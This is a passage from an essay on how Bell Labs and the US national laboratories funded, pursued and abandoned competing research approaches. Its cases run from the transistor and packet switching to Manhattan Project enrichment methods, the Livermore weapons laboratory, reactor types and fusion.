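Arora and colleagues think it unlikely that companies kept doing the same research and published less of it to protect their secrets, because the decline in publications was especially marked in basic and high-impact journals. A company worried about secrecy would be expected to avoid applied journals first. Science had not become less useful either, since patents continued to cite scientific papers at the same rate. The increase in telecommunications patents after 1984 therefore does not rule out a loss of long-range research. The number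 of highly cited Bell patents does not rule it out either, because some of the laboratory's most important ideas, such as information theory, were influential mainly through publications.

The same findings make it harder to blame the breakup for the whole decline. Publications fell in many industries that had no breakup, and Arora and colleagues found similar results for European companies. They link the decline to foreign competition and to companies narrowing their range of business. The Bell breakup brought both competition and a narrower business, so it could have contributed, but an intact AT&T would have faced some of the same pressures. Universities and small companies took on more of the search for new ideas, so science overall did not necessarily fall as much as corporate science.

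The two sides of this debate are partly describing different kinds of research. Opening the network probably brought more companies and more variety to telecommunications technology, but competition may have made it harder for Bell to support research with no clear product. Bell's researchers had benefited from secure, long-term funding from its telephone monopoly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute offers its scientists similar security in a field with many other funders, which suggests that such funding does not require exclusive control. However, the institute supports a few hundred biologists, which costs far less than supporting the thousands of scientists and engineers Bell's customers paid for through their telephone bills.

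## How Bell Labs chose and dropped lines of research

Telephone bills paid for Bell Labs, so its income depended little on whether any one project succeeded. John Pierce, an engineer who rose to a senior research post there, thought this a great advantage. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, Pierce (1975) contrasted a service's steady revenue with a manufacturer's fluctuating sales. Kelly, the Labs' director of research from 1936 and president from 1951, still had to fight for money. He twice submitted his resignation to the president of AT&T because he thought important work was underfunded, and both times he got the funds.

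Kelly divided the Labs' technical work into three parts. The first, research and "fundamental development" (turning new discoveries into usable methods and devices), had no schedule. Kelly wanted researchers to have as much freedom as university scientists, and he kept them in a separate unit under managers who had done research. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the technical staff, studied what the telephone network needed and decided which new systems to develop. Development engineers then followed the systems engineers' plan closely, from a laboratory model to a field-tested version to a final design for the factory.

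At Bell Labs, researchers could try an idea before anyone knew what it was for, but an expensive project needed evidence first. When the Labs considered building the Nike anti-aircraft missile, systems engineers found that existing knowledge was sufficient except in one area of radar. The project began only after researchers had closed that gap. Kelly believed that military projects that mixed research with development to save time had actually lost time.

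Pierce, who admired Kelly, warned that the system depended on inspired leadership. Without it, research could drift away from the company's purpose, the rest of the company could ignore research, and systems engineers could lose touch with both. Kelly made up his own mind and did not seek consensus. Pierce once saw an executive partly contradict Kelly in front of colleagues, and Kelly ignored the remark. Estill Green, who ran systems engineering, learned to hold his objections until the next morning, when Kelly would listen and usually change his position at least slightly.

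### The transistor

When Kelly became director of research, the telephone network relied on vacuum tubes to amplify calls, and tubes were still improving. Kelly's group had extended the life of one type from 1,000 to 80,000 hours. He still encouraged his physicists to look for something different. William Shockley, one of the transistor's three inventors, recalled being influenced by Kelly's push for new devices that the telephone business could use and by new theories about why copper oxide conducts current more easily in one direction. Together, these led him to a design that "would have worked as a transistor".

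Studying solids was a good decision given what Bell Labs knew at the time. The research was inexpensive, the network needed huge numbers of amplifiers and switches, and nobody had to give up tubes in the meantime. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025) quotes the historian Jon Gertner, who said Kelly gave his staff freedom because the odds in technology "have always tilted toward failure".

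Pursuing the transistor was also an easy decision for a monopolist. AT&T sold telephone service and made tubes mainly for its own use, so a better amplifier would cut its costs without replacing a source of income. Arrow's replacement effect therefore gave it little reason to hold back. For the same reason, the transistor is weak evidence of how Bell would treat an invention that threatened its revenue.

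After the invention of the transistor, Kelly set up a separate group to work out how to design transistors for practical use, so that the scientists could go on with research. The success also changed which research the Labs favored. Pierce recalled that for years afterwards "nothing was any good" there unless it was solid-state. He may have been exaggerating, and the Labs had excellent evidence for their enthusiasm, but they were probably less willing to consider a proposal for a better tube than they had been before.

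### Magnetic recording and the answering machine

The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen first recorded speech on magnetised steel wire in 1898 and intended his machine to answer telephones. Bell Labs greatly improved the method in the 1930s. Hickman's *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* described a recorder that ran steel tape at 16 inches a second, whereas earlier machines had commonly needed six to ten feet a second, and that held half an hour of sound on a nine-inch coil. The paper appeared in the Bell System's own technical journal, so the company was not hiding the research.

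Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, which draws on research by the historian Mark Clark, reports that for six months in 1934 people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave one of their own. AT&T kept the technology from its customers for another 17 years.

AT&T's executives, not the Labs' researchers, made this decision. One executive wrote in 1930 that if callers thought there might be a recorder on the line, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". From 1936, according to Recording History's *AT&T’s Response*, AT&T let customers forward their calls to live-operator answering services. For years, AT&T and its federal regulator also banned the use of other companies' answering machines.

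The executives' concern about privacy had some basis. In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to require a warning beep on recorded calls, according to a legal document held by the Reagan Library. But the executives had little evidence that people would stop using the telephone, and their ban prevented anyone from gathering it in the United States. They could have looked to Europe, where people used such machines widely, according to the historian Morton in *Answering Machines*. This refusal is the hardest of the four to defend, since AT&T could have tested its fear cheaply in a single city.

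The ban probably did less damage to magnetic recording as a science. MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* (1998) attributes the technology's slow start mainly to recording on solid steel, which has poor magnetic properties. In 1927 the German chemist Fritz Pfleumer coated paper tape with steel particles. The German company AEG used a later plastic version in its Magnetophon recorder, which American soldiers brought home after the Second World War. Magnetic tape then spread to radio, music, computing and television. Bell's engineers had been improving steel, and it is impossible to know whether more support would have led them to switch to coated tape.

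### Packet switching

In 1959 Paul Baran joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and began to design a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. He described the project in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990). The network would have no centre and would divide each message into blocks of 1,024 bits, which a mesh of small computers would route independently. Engineers now call this method packet switching. Baran calculated that a mesh with three or four times the minimum number of links would be almost as robust as possible.

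Baran wanted AT&T to build the network because it controlled all long-distance lines. Its senior technical managers told him the idea could not work. In their analogue system, noise and distortion accumulated along the route, so a call never went through more than five switches. Digital equipment avoids this by regenerating the signal at each step, and Bell Labs was already developing such equipment. Baran recalled that the Labs' digital specialists understood him easily, but that AT&T's headquarters considered them impractical.

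Headquarters also objected that the design did not fit the existing network. AT&T was replacing analogue units with digital ones one at a time, and everything it added had to work with its old equipment, but Baran's plan required a different structure from the start. After an exasperating meeting, Jack Osterman, an AT&T manager, gave him another reason: even if it worked, "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves".

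Baran had reason to resent AT&T and was speaking nearly 30 years later, but another pioneer of computer networks is more sympathetic. Kleinrock (2026), in *History of Tier 1 Networks*, wrote that he and his colleagues had thought AT&T foolish, but that he now understood the decision. The network would have cost about a billion dollars, and there was little demand for data communications. Kleinrock considers the refusal sensible in the short term but a mistake in the long term. That seems a fair judgement of the investment, though it does not excuse AT&T for insisting that the method was technically impossible when some of its own experts disagreed.

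AT&T's opposition was only one reason Baran's plan ended. RAND formally recommended the plan to the Air Force in 1965, and an independent review supported it. The Department of Defense then assigned the work to its Defense Communications Agency, which Baran believed had almost no digital expertise. He and a sympathetic Pentagon official agreed that the agency should not get the money, because opponents would treat a failed first trial as proof that the idea was unworkable, which could lead funders to drop the better approach.

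In 1969, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, launched the ARPANET, a packet-switched network that ran on lines leased from AT&T. AT&T declined to get involved in the early 1970s, although participants disagree about what ARPA offered. Cerf (2019), in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, wrote that as far as he knew, ARPA had invited AT&T to participate but not to take over. The same exchange quotes Larry Roberts, who led the project at ARPA, as saying that ARPA formally approached AT&T about taking over the network. AT&T's Washington staff were enthusiastic because leased lines brought in revenue, but Roberts heard that Bell Labs had found the network "not compatible with the plan".

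Researchers at the Labs were meanwhile building data networks. Pierce's *Network for Block Switching of Data* (1972) proposed one in which addressed blocks of data travelled around connected loops. Kropfl's *An Experimental Data Block Switching System* (1972) described working hardware for it. The Labs' scientists were thus free to explore the approach and preserve knowledge of it, but the company would not adopt it, so the public got no service from it. Research that the company would not adopt was one of the dangers Pierce later described.

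Roberts left ARPA in 1972 to run Telenet, which applied to the FCC to sell packet-switched services over lines leased from AT&T, according to History of Computer Communications. AT&T launched its own data service, Net 1000, in 1983 and closed it a year later, losing around $1 billion by Kleinrock's estimate. The service bundled data transmission with storage and computing that large companies did not need.

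AT&T's lack of interest may have helped packet switching. In the discussion that includes Kleinrock's message, John Day recalls that European telephone monopolies took the technology seriously much earlier and obstructed a network that researchers were trying to build. Day thinks the United States was lucky that AT&T stayed away for so long. A dominant institution can hold back an approach either by rejecting it or by adopting it and excluding everyone else.

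### Speech recognition and machine translation

In 1969 Pierce published a letter about speech recognition that helped end research on it at Bell Labs, where he worked. In its summary, reproduced in an IEEE (2021) presentation, he wrote that speech recognition "has glamor" and money but that its results were less glamorous. He thought general-purpose recognition seemed far away and special-purpose recognition was severely limited. He also compared the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", as quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

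The speech researcher Furui (2015) summarises the argument behind Pierce's insults in *Whither Speech Recognition?*. People hear only part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory, which is why a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. A general speech recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also complained that researchers had spent a great deal of time and money without establishing anything basic or certain.

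Furui writes that this view stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs. It resumed a few years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived on assignment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Pierce was right about the main difficulty. The systems that later succeeded supplied some of the knowledge of language he thought was missing by combining the sounds with statistics about which words tend to follow which. Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* traces this approach to James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1970s and to groups at IBM and Bell Labs over the following decade. But these systems learned their statistics from recorded data and did not need anything like a native speaker's intelligence. Pierce also underestimated limited systems. *Speech Recognition Research At AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1989) lists call routing among the typical uses of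 a system that recognises single words, so the technology had an application in AT&T's own business. His criticisms justified asking for better experiments but were a weak reason to stop the research.

The letter did limited damage because Bell was one of several places where people could do this research. *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (Vicens, 1969), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, had ARPA sponsorship six months before the letter appeared.

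Pierce had already influenced another field that depended more heavily on one sponsor. He chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government agencies funding machine translation research set up in 1964. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, cost twice as much, and had no prospect of useful results soon. Pierce's covering letter to the report, ALPAC (1966), still supported research on language and machine aids for human translators.

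The sponsors largely stopped paying for machine translation anyway. *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996) says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made interest in the subject "almost shameful". Hutchins's later history, *Machine Translation*, says the report ended most research funding for the next decade, and that research revived in the 1980s with new approaches. Even a decade is much longer than the gap in speech recognition research at Bell Labs.

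ALPAC made a better case than Pierce's letter because it compared existing systems with human translators on cost and quality. Its conclusion was reasonable for agencies that wanted translations soon, but less useful as a guide to long-term research, since a poor result from the first generation of systems is weak evidence about untried methods. The two fields differed in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a sceptic does more lasting harm when there are few other funders to persuade.

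### The millimetre waveguide

In the 1950s and 1960s, Bell expected to replace the microwave towers that carried long-distance calls with millimetre waveguides, buried metal pipes that carried radio waves of much higher frequency. According to the Bell System's technical journal, quoted in Nick vs Networking's *How AT&T tried (and failed) at mmWave Deployments the 1960s before 5G*, engineers began developing the first system in 1959 and gave it up in 1962 because its amplifier tubes were expensive and unreliable and it could carry more traffic than the network needed. The decision was sensible and suggests that Bell could drop a favoured project.

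Bell (1988) recounts in *1970 Fiber optics* that in mid-1963 Stewart Miller, who led the microwave research, told more than thirty waveguide researchers to finish their projects and turn to optical communication. They started with hollow pipes rather than glass fibres. According to an account from the optics society Optica, Bell Labs spent the 1960s studying how to send laser beams through these pipes. It expected millimetre waveguides to come first and lasers to follow, over a period of decades.

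Light was an unpromising way to carry signals at the time. A researcher at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories (STL) in Britain calculated that a silvered tube would lose only 1.6 decibels of light per kilometre, which would let about 69% through. Optics & Photonics News' *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision of Charles Kao* reports that the measured loss was more than 125 decibels, which would leave less than a trillionth. STL still preferred light to millimetre waves and had ended its waveguide programme by 1965. In 1966 its researchers, including Charles Kao, proposed sending light through glass fibres.

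The American glass company Corning made a fibre with low enough losses for telecommunications in 1970, the same year that Bell Labs produced a semiconductor laser that worked at room temperature. Bell abandoned its hollow optical pipes in 1972 but kept developing a new version of the millimetre waveguide. *WT4 Millimeter Waveguide System* (Warters, 1977) described a design that could carry 475,000 two-way calls and gave results from a 14-kilometre test line. Fibre carried live telephone traffic in a British field test the same year, and the waveguide never went into commercial service.

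AT&T's decision to continue its waveguide work after 1970 looks like a sunk-cost mistake, but it could also have been a sensible hedge. In 1970 Corning had a laboratory result for fibre, while Bell's engineers had years of experience with waveguides. Completing one long test was a small expense compared with the risk of running out of capacity on a national network. The hedge became harder to justify as fibre improved. It is unclear who made the decision or what they expected fibre to cost, so the dates alone are not enough to show whether it was a mistake.

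Bell's clearer mistake was to assume that it controlled the order in which technologies would arrive. It decided when to replace its own network, so it could plan to introduce optical communication only after waveguides had been in use for years. Corning had no reason to follow that timetable. If Bell had been the only institution able to work on glass fibres, the technologies might well have arrived in the order it planned.

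### Who kept the dropped lines alive

Bell was eventually able to take up answering machines, data networks, speech recognition and fibre partly because others had kept working on them. AEG, ARPA, Carnegie Mellon and Corning had their own money or customers, so they did not need to convince Bell that they were right.

Some outsiders still needed access to AT&T's network. ARPA and Telenet could lease AT&T's lines and run a different kind of network over them, so they could show publicly that packet switching worked while AT&T remained sceptical. American makers of answering machines could not connect their products to the network until the rules changed after the war. Permission to connect may therefore matter as much as a second source of funding when an approach is useful only as part of a larger system.

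The reasons for a refusal also affect what could reverse it. Better evidence might have persuaded Pierce that simple speech recognition was worthwhile, and a growing market for data eventually brought AT&T into computer networks. More evidence that packet switching worked would not have answered Osterman's objection, because a successful network would have been a more dangerous competitor. When an approach threatens the institution's business, a rival sponsor or a regulator probably has to decide whether it goes ahead.

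These cases cannot show how often Bell chose badly. Historians remember each dropped line because somebody else made it succeed. If Bell rejected a promising idea and nobody else took it up, there would be no later success to draw their attention. Bell Labs' official account, *A History of Engineering and Science in the Bell System* (1984), has a similar limitation. Its volume on communications research covers areas with "a direct bearing on communications", which could easily exclude ideas that never reached the network.

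The same selection also makes Bell's managers look worse than they were, because they must have rightly turned down many proposals, and few people write histories of those. Estimating their error rate would require a list of everything they refused and some way to find out what those ideas could have become.

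## Weapons, reactors and fusion in the US national laboratories

Other companies and agencies took up several of the lines of research that Bell dropped, but outsiders had much less opportunity to pursue nuclear research. A 1946 law made the US government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided what its national laboratories would study. The commission and its successors maintained the widest range of approaches in weapons research, a narrower range in reactors and the narrowest in fusion.

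### Several routes to the bomb

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, or uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium. In early 1942 nobody had a useful quantity of either. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the metal and only about 1% lighter. Physicists could try to separate it by pumping uranium gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), spinning the gas in a centrifuge, or bending a beam of charged atoms with a magnet (the electromagnetic method). To make plutonium, they could build a reactor, then called a pile, with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

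In May 1942 the project's leaders decided to push all of these methods towards production. Scherer counts five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) counts four, probably because it treats the piles as one. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes James Conant, the Harvard president who helped run the project. Conant thought the five methods looked equally promising but that one might deliver six months or a year before another, so dropping some early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

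The changes in ranking that the Department of Energy and Scherer describe support Conant's view:

| Date | How the methods looked |
|---|---|
| 1940 | Many scientists favour the centrifuge. One electromagnetic instrument would need 27,000 years to separate a gram. |
| July 1941 | A British committee recommends gaseous diffusion and dismisses the alternatives. |
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge look best. |
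| March 1942 | Results at Berkeley make the electromagnetic method look like a short cut. |
| November 1942 | The leaders cancel the centrifuge and rank gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic plant and the first pile. |
| December 1942 | A review committee puts gaseous diffusion first and doubts the electromagnetic method. |

That autumn the project's scientific committee considered committing entirely to the electromagnetic method, until Conant dissuaded it. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September, wanted to build merely promising methods alongside good ones, because "time was more important than money". The project built full-size plants for the three surviving methods without the usual pilot stage. By the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion.

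The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge because Westinghouse's test machine vibrated so badly that its parts kept failing. That was reasonable for a project that needed a bomb within three years. But in the 1950s a Soviet group that included the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed a much simpler centrifuge, and machines of this kind now enrich nearly all the world's reactor fuel, using a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needed. The United States had meanwhile built three enormous diffusion plants, and it ran the last until 2013. It also returned to centrifuges, but in 1985 it cancelled a large centrifuge plant in Ohio in favour of a laser method that never reached commercial use.

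Liquid thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot pipe and a cold one, was another discarded method that later proved useful. A government committee decided in 1940 that it was not worth pursuing, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the navy, which wanted enriched uranium for its own purposes. By the spring of 1944 both main separation plants were behind schedule, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, suggested using Abelson's process to enrich the uranium slightly as a first step. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's equipment. From early 1945 the project ran the methods in sequence, with thermal and gaseous diffusion feeding the electromagnetic plant.

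Lenfle argues that the theory of parallel paths leaves out the possibility of combining approaches, because it assumes that a sponsor will compare them and pick one. No uranium separation method was good enough alone, but together they produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It was also lucky that the navy had kept funding a rejected method.

### From the plutonium gun to implosion

Los Alamos followed the same policy in designing the bomb itself. Its first choice was a gun that would fire one piece of fissionable material into another to form a mass large enough to explode. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, because plutonium was the less familiar material and the laboratory expected a uranium gun to be easy after that. Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to study implosion, in which conventional explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it from all sides. An even smaller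 group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. In the planned gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another, stray neutrons from this fission would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. By July further measurements had convinced Oppenheimer and Groves that a plutonium gun would never work. Los Alamos could still use the gun design with uranium, but it did not have enough uranium, and it had no bomb design for the large supply of plutonium it expected.

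Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. Implosion was extremely difficult because the explosion had to squeeze the core evenly, and some scientists doubted this could be done. But the small group had been working on it for more than a year, and the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested important improvements in the autumn of 1943. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it in New Mexico on 16 July. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August used the same design.

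A minority approach can be useful without an equal share of the budget. The implosion group had far fewer people than the gun programme, but it kept enough expertise for the laboratory to expand the work quickly when the favoured design failed. This shift depended on an indisputable physical measurement and a director willing to give up a design he had backed. Moving most of a laboratory's staff would be harder if the evidence against the favoured approach were ambiguous.

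### Why the government founded a second weapons laboratory

After the war Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Its hydrogen bomb research narrowed, and until 1951 nearly all of it concerned one design, the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a separate mass of fusion fuel. Calculations increasingly suggested that this design would not work. In March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different arrangement that used radiation from the fission bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it.

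Teller thought Los Alamos was not doing enough on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory, with Air Force support. Oppenheimer, an influential adviser to the AEC, and Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, led the opposition to it. In the traditional account, the commission was complacent and wanted to protect Los Alamos. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, considers that account partisan and incomplete, and gives more credit to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

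Lawrence had persuaded the commission to build a giant particle accelerator at a disused naval air station in Livermore. It was supposed to make plutonium and other bomb materials, but it never worked reliably, and new uranium discoveries removed much of the need for it. In 1951, a team of young Berkeley physicists who had prepared their equipment at Livermore measured a test explosion in the Pacific. Lawrence could therefore offer the commission a site and a trained staff, and accepting them was a much smaller commitment than founding a new Los Alamos. Oppenheimer and Dean both later testified that this offer had helped to change their minds.

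The laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, produced explosions so small that some observers called them "fizzles". The laboratory still grew, to well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million by 1954, and its designs began to succeed in 1955. A funder that dropped an approach after its first failure would have closed the laboratory before then.

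Los Alamos found the design for the first hydrogen bomb more than a year before its rival, Livermore, opened. The first full test came in November 1952, when Livermore was two months old. The threat of a competitor may have encouraged Los Alamos to hurry, but the timing gives little support to the claim that competition between working laboratories produced the breakthrough.

### What the rivalry changed

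The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes Livermore as a laboratory the government founded to compete with Los Alamos and try deliberately different designs. According to Hacker, however, the commission had not given Livermore a precise mission, and its first director, Herbert York, expected the laboratory mainly to support Los Alamos with measurements while also developing some longer-range ideas.

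The difference in approach may have come more from the laboratories' incentives than from the original plan. Sybil Francis's MIT dissertation, *Warhead politics*, attributes it to military demand, congressional support for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab", and an informal rule against duplicating work. A new laboratory that repeated Los Alamos's designs would have had trouble justifying its budget. However, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) cites Francis as saying that the plan was for Livermore to compete with Los Alamos and create new ideas.

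The best-known result is the warhead for the navy's Polaris missile. Teller promised a weapon small enough to launch from a submarine, which meant less than a tenth the size of any earlier warhead of its kind, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The navy deployed Livermore's design in 1960. The National Academies count more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and credit them with smaller warheads and better safety systems. Their committee relied partly on experts from the laboratories and on its own members' experience, and no comparable American programme had only one laboratory. There is therefore stronger evidence that the rivals explored different designs than that one well-run laboratory would have done worse.

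The laboratories also checked each other's work. Los Alamos showed that Livermore's plan for an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was infeasible. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed Los Alamos's W88 warhead, which it judged unsafe, and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reports that this judgement was wrong. Competition can make reviewers more independent, but it can also make them too harsh. It also helped outsiders. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found that the best place to hear about one laboratory's problems was the other laboratory.

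This arrangement cost money. Rezendes (1992), in *Nuclear Weapons Complex*, told Congress that the two laboratories had a "deliberately redundant" system for research, development and testing. Each had about 40 experienced weapon designers, its own supercomputers and its own equipment for studying explosives. Much of this duplication supported different approaches to weapon design. For example, to reduce the danger of scattering plutonium in an accident, Los Alamos replaced the plutonium in one component with uranium, while Livermore kept the plutonium but separated it from the explosives. Each laboratory also borrowed from the other's designs.

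The laboratories estimated that combining some facilities would save $50 million to $100 million a year, which they considered small compared with the cost of the whole weapons complex. Both had an interest in that conclusion because they wanted to keep the two-laboratory system. A 2005 government task force, however, complained of redundant facilities and "excessive competition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration*.

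The second laboratory also created a second group of influential people with an interest in weapons research. In June 1957, while American diplomats were discussing a temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests, Lawrence, Teller and their colleague Mark Mills told President Eisenhower that they could already reduce a bomb's fallout by 95%. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the three men expected further development to remove nearly all of it, which gave the president a reason to continue testing. The National Security Archive lists the weapons laboratories among the powerful opponents of a complete test ban. A government that creates a competing laboratory to improve its choice of designs may therefore find it harder to stop testing later, although Los Alamos might have lobbied just as hard alone.

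### How submarines shaped civil reactors

Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's programme to build a submarine reactor, developed two designs. Westinghouse built one cooled by ordinary water under high pressure, and General Electric built one cooled by liquid sodium. The water-cooled submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955 and performed very well. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed in 1957 but had leaks in its steam system, and the navy replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one. This was a good example of parallel paths, because the navy tried both designs at full size before settling on one.

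The choice suited submarines, which need a compact reactor and can afford expensive fuel. A power station on land has different requirements, but the government wanted one quickly to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor that Rickover's team was designing for an aircraft carrier. The AEC had the team turn the design into a civil power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began operating in December 1957.

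In 1954 the commission began a five-year programme to build five kinds of reactor, including designs cooled by sodium and designs with fuel dissolved in water. But the water-cooled designs had the advantage of years of naval engineering and trained staff. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete water-cooled plants at fixed prices, and lost heavily on them. The offers attracted customers, and American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967 alone, before anyone knew from experience what the large new plants cost to run.

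In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan uses this history as a case of increasing returns and argues that reactors using light water (ordinary water) won mainly because the navy had developed them early and intensively. By the time other designs were ready for the market, utilities, manufacturers and regulators already knew light water well. France gave up its own gas-cooled graphite reactors for the American type in 1969. About four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water.

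Cowan reports that many engineers considered light water inferior to gas-cooled or heavy-water designs. Canada's heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so their owners do not need to enrich it, and for years the reactors were among the most reliable in the world. Gas-cooled designs have a poorer record. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays, and the American one at Fort St Vrain in Colorado was out of service for much of its short life. These failures make it hard to argue that the navy diverted the industry from an obviously better reactor, but they do not settle which design would have been best after equal development, because a design with little operating experience will usually have more faults.

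The case that reactor development was path-dependent is stronger than the case that the resulting choice of reactor was a mistake. The navy's decision probably determined which reactor the civil industry built, although the navy was not trying to choose a civil reactor. Canada and Britain could keep developing other designs because their governments paid for them.

### The end of the molten-salt reactor

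The AEC expected uranium to become scarce and wanted a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. It favoured the fast breeder, which is cooled by liquid sodium and turns ordinary uranium into plutonium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee instead favoured a molten-salt reactor. Its fuel was dissolved in a hot liquid salt that circulated through the core, so operators could in principle remove waste and add fuel without shutting down. The salt stayed at low pressure, and the design could breed new fuel from thorium.

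The molten-salt reactor came from an attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which the government cancelled in 1961. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, had helped to invent the water-cooled reactor and now championed molten salt for power stations. The laboratory's eight-megawatt Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment ran from 1965 to 1969, for the equivalent of about a year and a half at full power. In 1968 it became the first reactor to run on uranium-233, the fuel that a thorium breeder would produce.

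Oak Ridge wanted to build a larger version. But in 1971 President Nixon made a demonstration of the fast breeder a national goal, and the AEC was already spending well over $100 million a year on fast breeders, compared with around $5 million on molten salt. In January 1973 the commission told Oak Ridge to end the molten-salt programme. It revived the programme in 1974, but its successor agency closed it for good in 1976. The programme had also lost its most prominent defender in 1973, when Weinberg lost the directorship after disputes over reactor safety.

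The commission set out its technical objections in *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (1972). The small reactor had not bred any fuel, and nobody had operated the chemical plant that would continuously clean the salt. The metal that held the salt had developed surface cracks. Radioactive tritium could escape through hot pipes, and workers would need remote tools to repair equipment contaminated by the fuel. The planned reactor would also have bred fuel slowly, producing about 1.06 new fuel atoms for each one it used, while fast breeders aimed for 1.2 or more. The slow breeding mattered because the commission expected electricity demand to keep doubling every decade.

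These were good reasons not to order a commercial plant, but weaker reasons to stop the research. A few more years of work could have answered several of the open questions, and Oak Ridge had already found changes to the metal that reduced the cracking. The fast breeder had serious problems too. In 1972, the commission's planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, was expected to cost about $700 million. Congress cancelled it in 1983, after the estimate had risen to several billion. By then demand for electricity was growing more slowly and uranium was plentiful, so the country did not need either kind of breeder soon.

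MacPherson, who had directed the molten-salt programme, gave a mostly political explanation in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985). He argued that only people at Oak Ridge really understood the technology, whereas the fast breeder supported jobs and contracts in many parts of the country. When molten salt was ready for a large increase in funding, the commission could not justify taking the money from the fast breeder. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), Weinberg similarly concluded that the programme ended because it was too different from the main line of development.

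Both men had devoted much of their careers to the reactor, so they were not neutral judges, but their account fits the budgets. The AEC could have funded the whole molten-salt programme with a few percent of its fast breeder budget. Because the AEC was so worried about fuel, this would have been a cheap hedge.

Nobody has resolved whether the dropped design was better. Oak Ridge's experiment worked well as a small reactor but was difficult to clean up. In the 1990s workers found that uranium had moved out of the stored salt and into the pipes and a filter. China has since used Oak Ridge's published reports to develop a two-megawatt thorium reactor in the Gobi Desert, which started up in 2023. Another country therefore took up the design, but only several decades later, and a plant large enough to compare with a commercial water-cooled reactor is still years away.

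### Fusion moves to the tokamak

American fusion research was more varied in the 1960s than it later became. Princeton favoured the stellarator, which confines plasma with twisted magnetic coils. Livermore used magnetic mirrors, and Los Alamos tried to squeeze plasma with sudden electric currents. In most of these machines the plasma escaped far too quickly.

At a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich reported that a tokamak called T-3 had reached about ten million degrees and held its heat at least ten times better than a widely used formula predicted. Many Western scientists doubted the temperature measurements. Artsimovich invited a British team to bring its own laser equipment to Moscow, and in 1969 the team confirmed the results. Princeton converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak within about a year and soon obtained similar performance.

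There was good reason for this convergence, since the evidence came from a full experiment and a rival group had checked it with an independent method. American spending on magnetic fusion then grew roughly tenfold during the 1970s, leaving enough money for mirrors as well. Livermore's improved version, the tandem mirror, placed an electrically charged plug of plasma at each end to reduce the leak. The laboratory adopted this idea after starting its large test facility, so it enlarged and redesigned the machine during construction.

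Spending on magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in 1984 and had fallen to about $240 million by 1996, a cut of roughly two-thirds after inflation. As the budget shrank, the Department of Energy protected its main tokamaks and shut down Livermore's mirror machine in 1986, before it ran an experiment. Tokamaks had produced much better data by then, and Livermore's smaller tandem mirrors had not worked well at the densities a reactor would need. But if mirrors looked too unpromising to test, the department should have canceled the machine before building it.

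### What private money has revived

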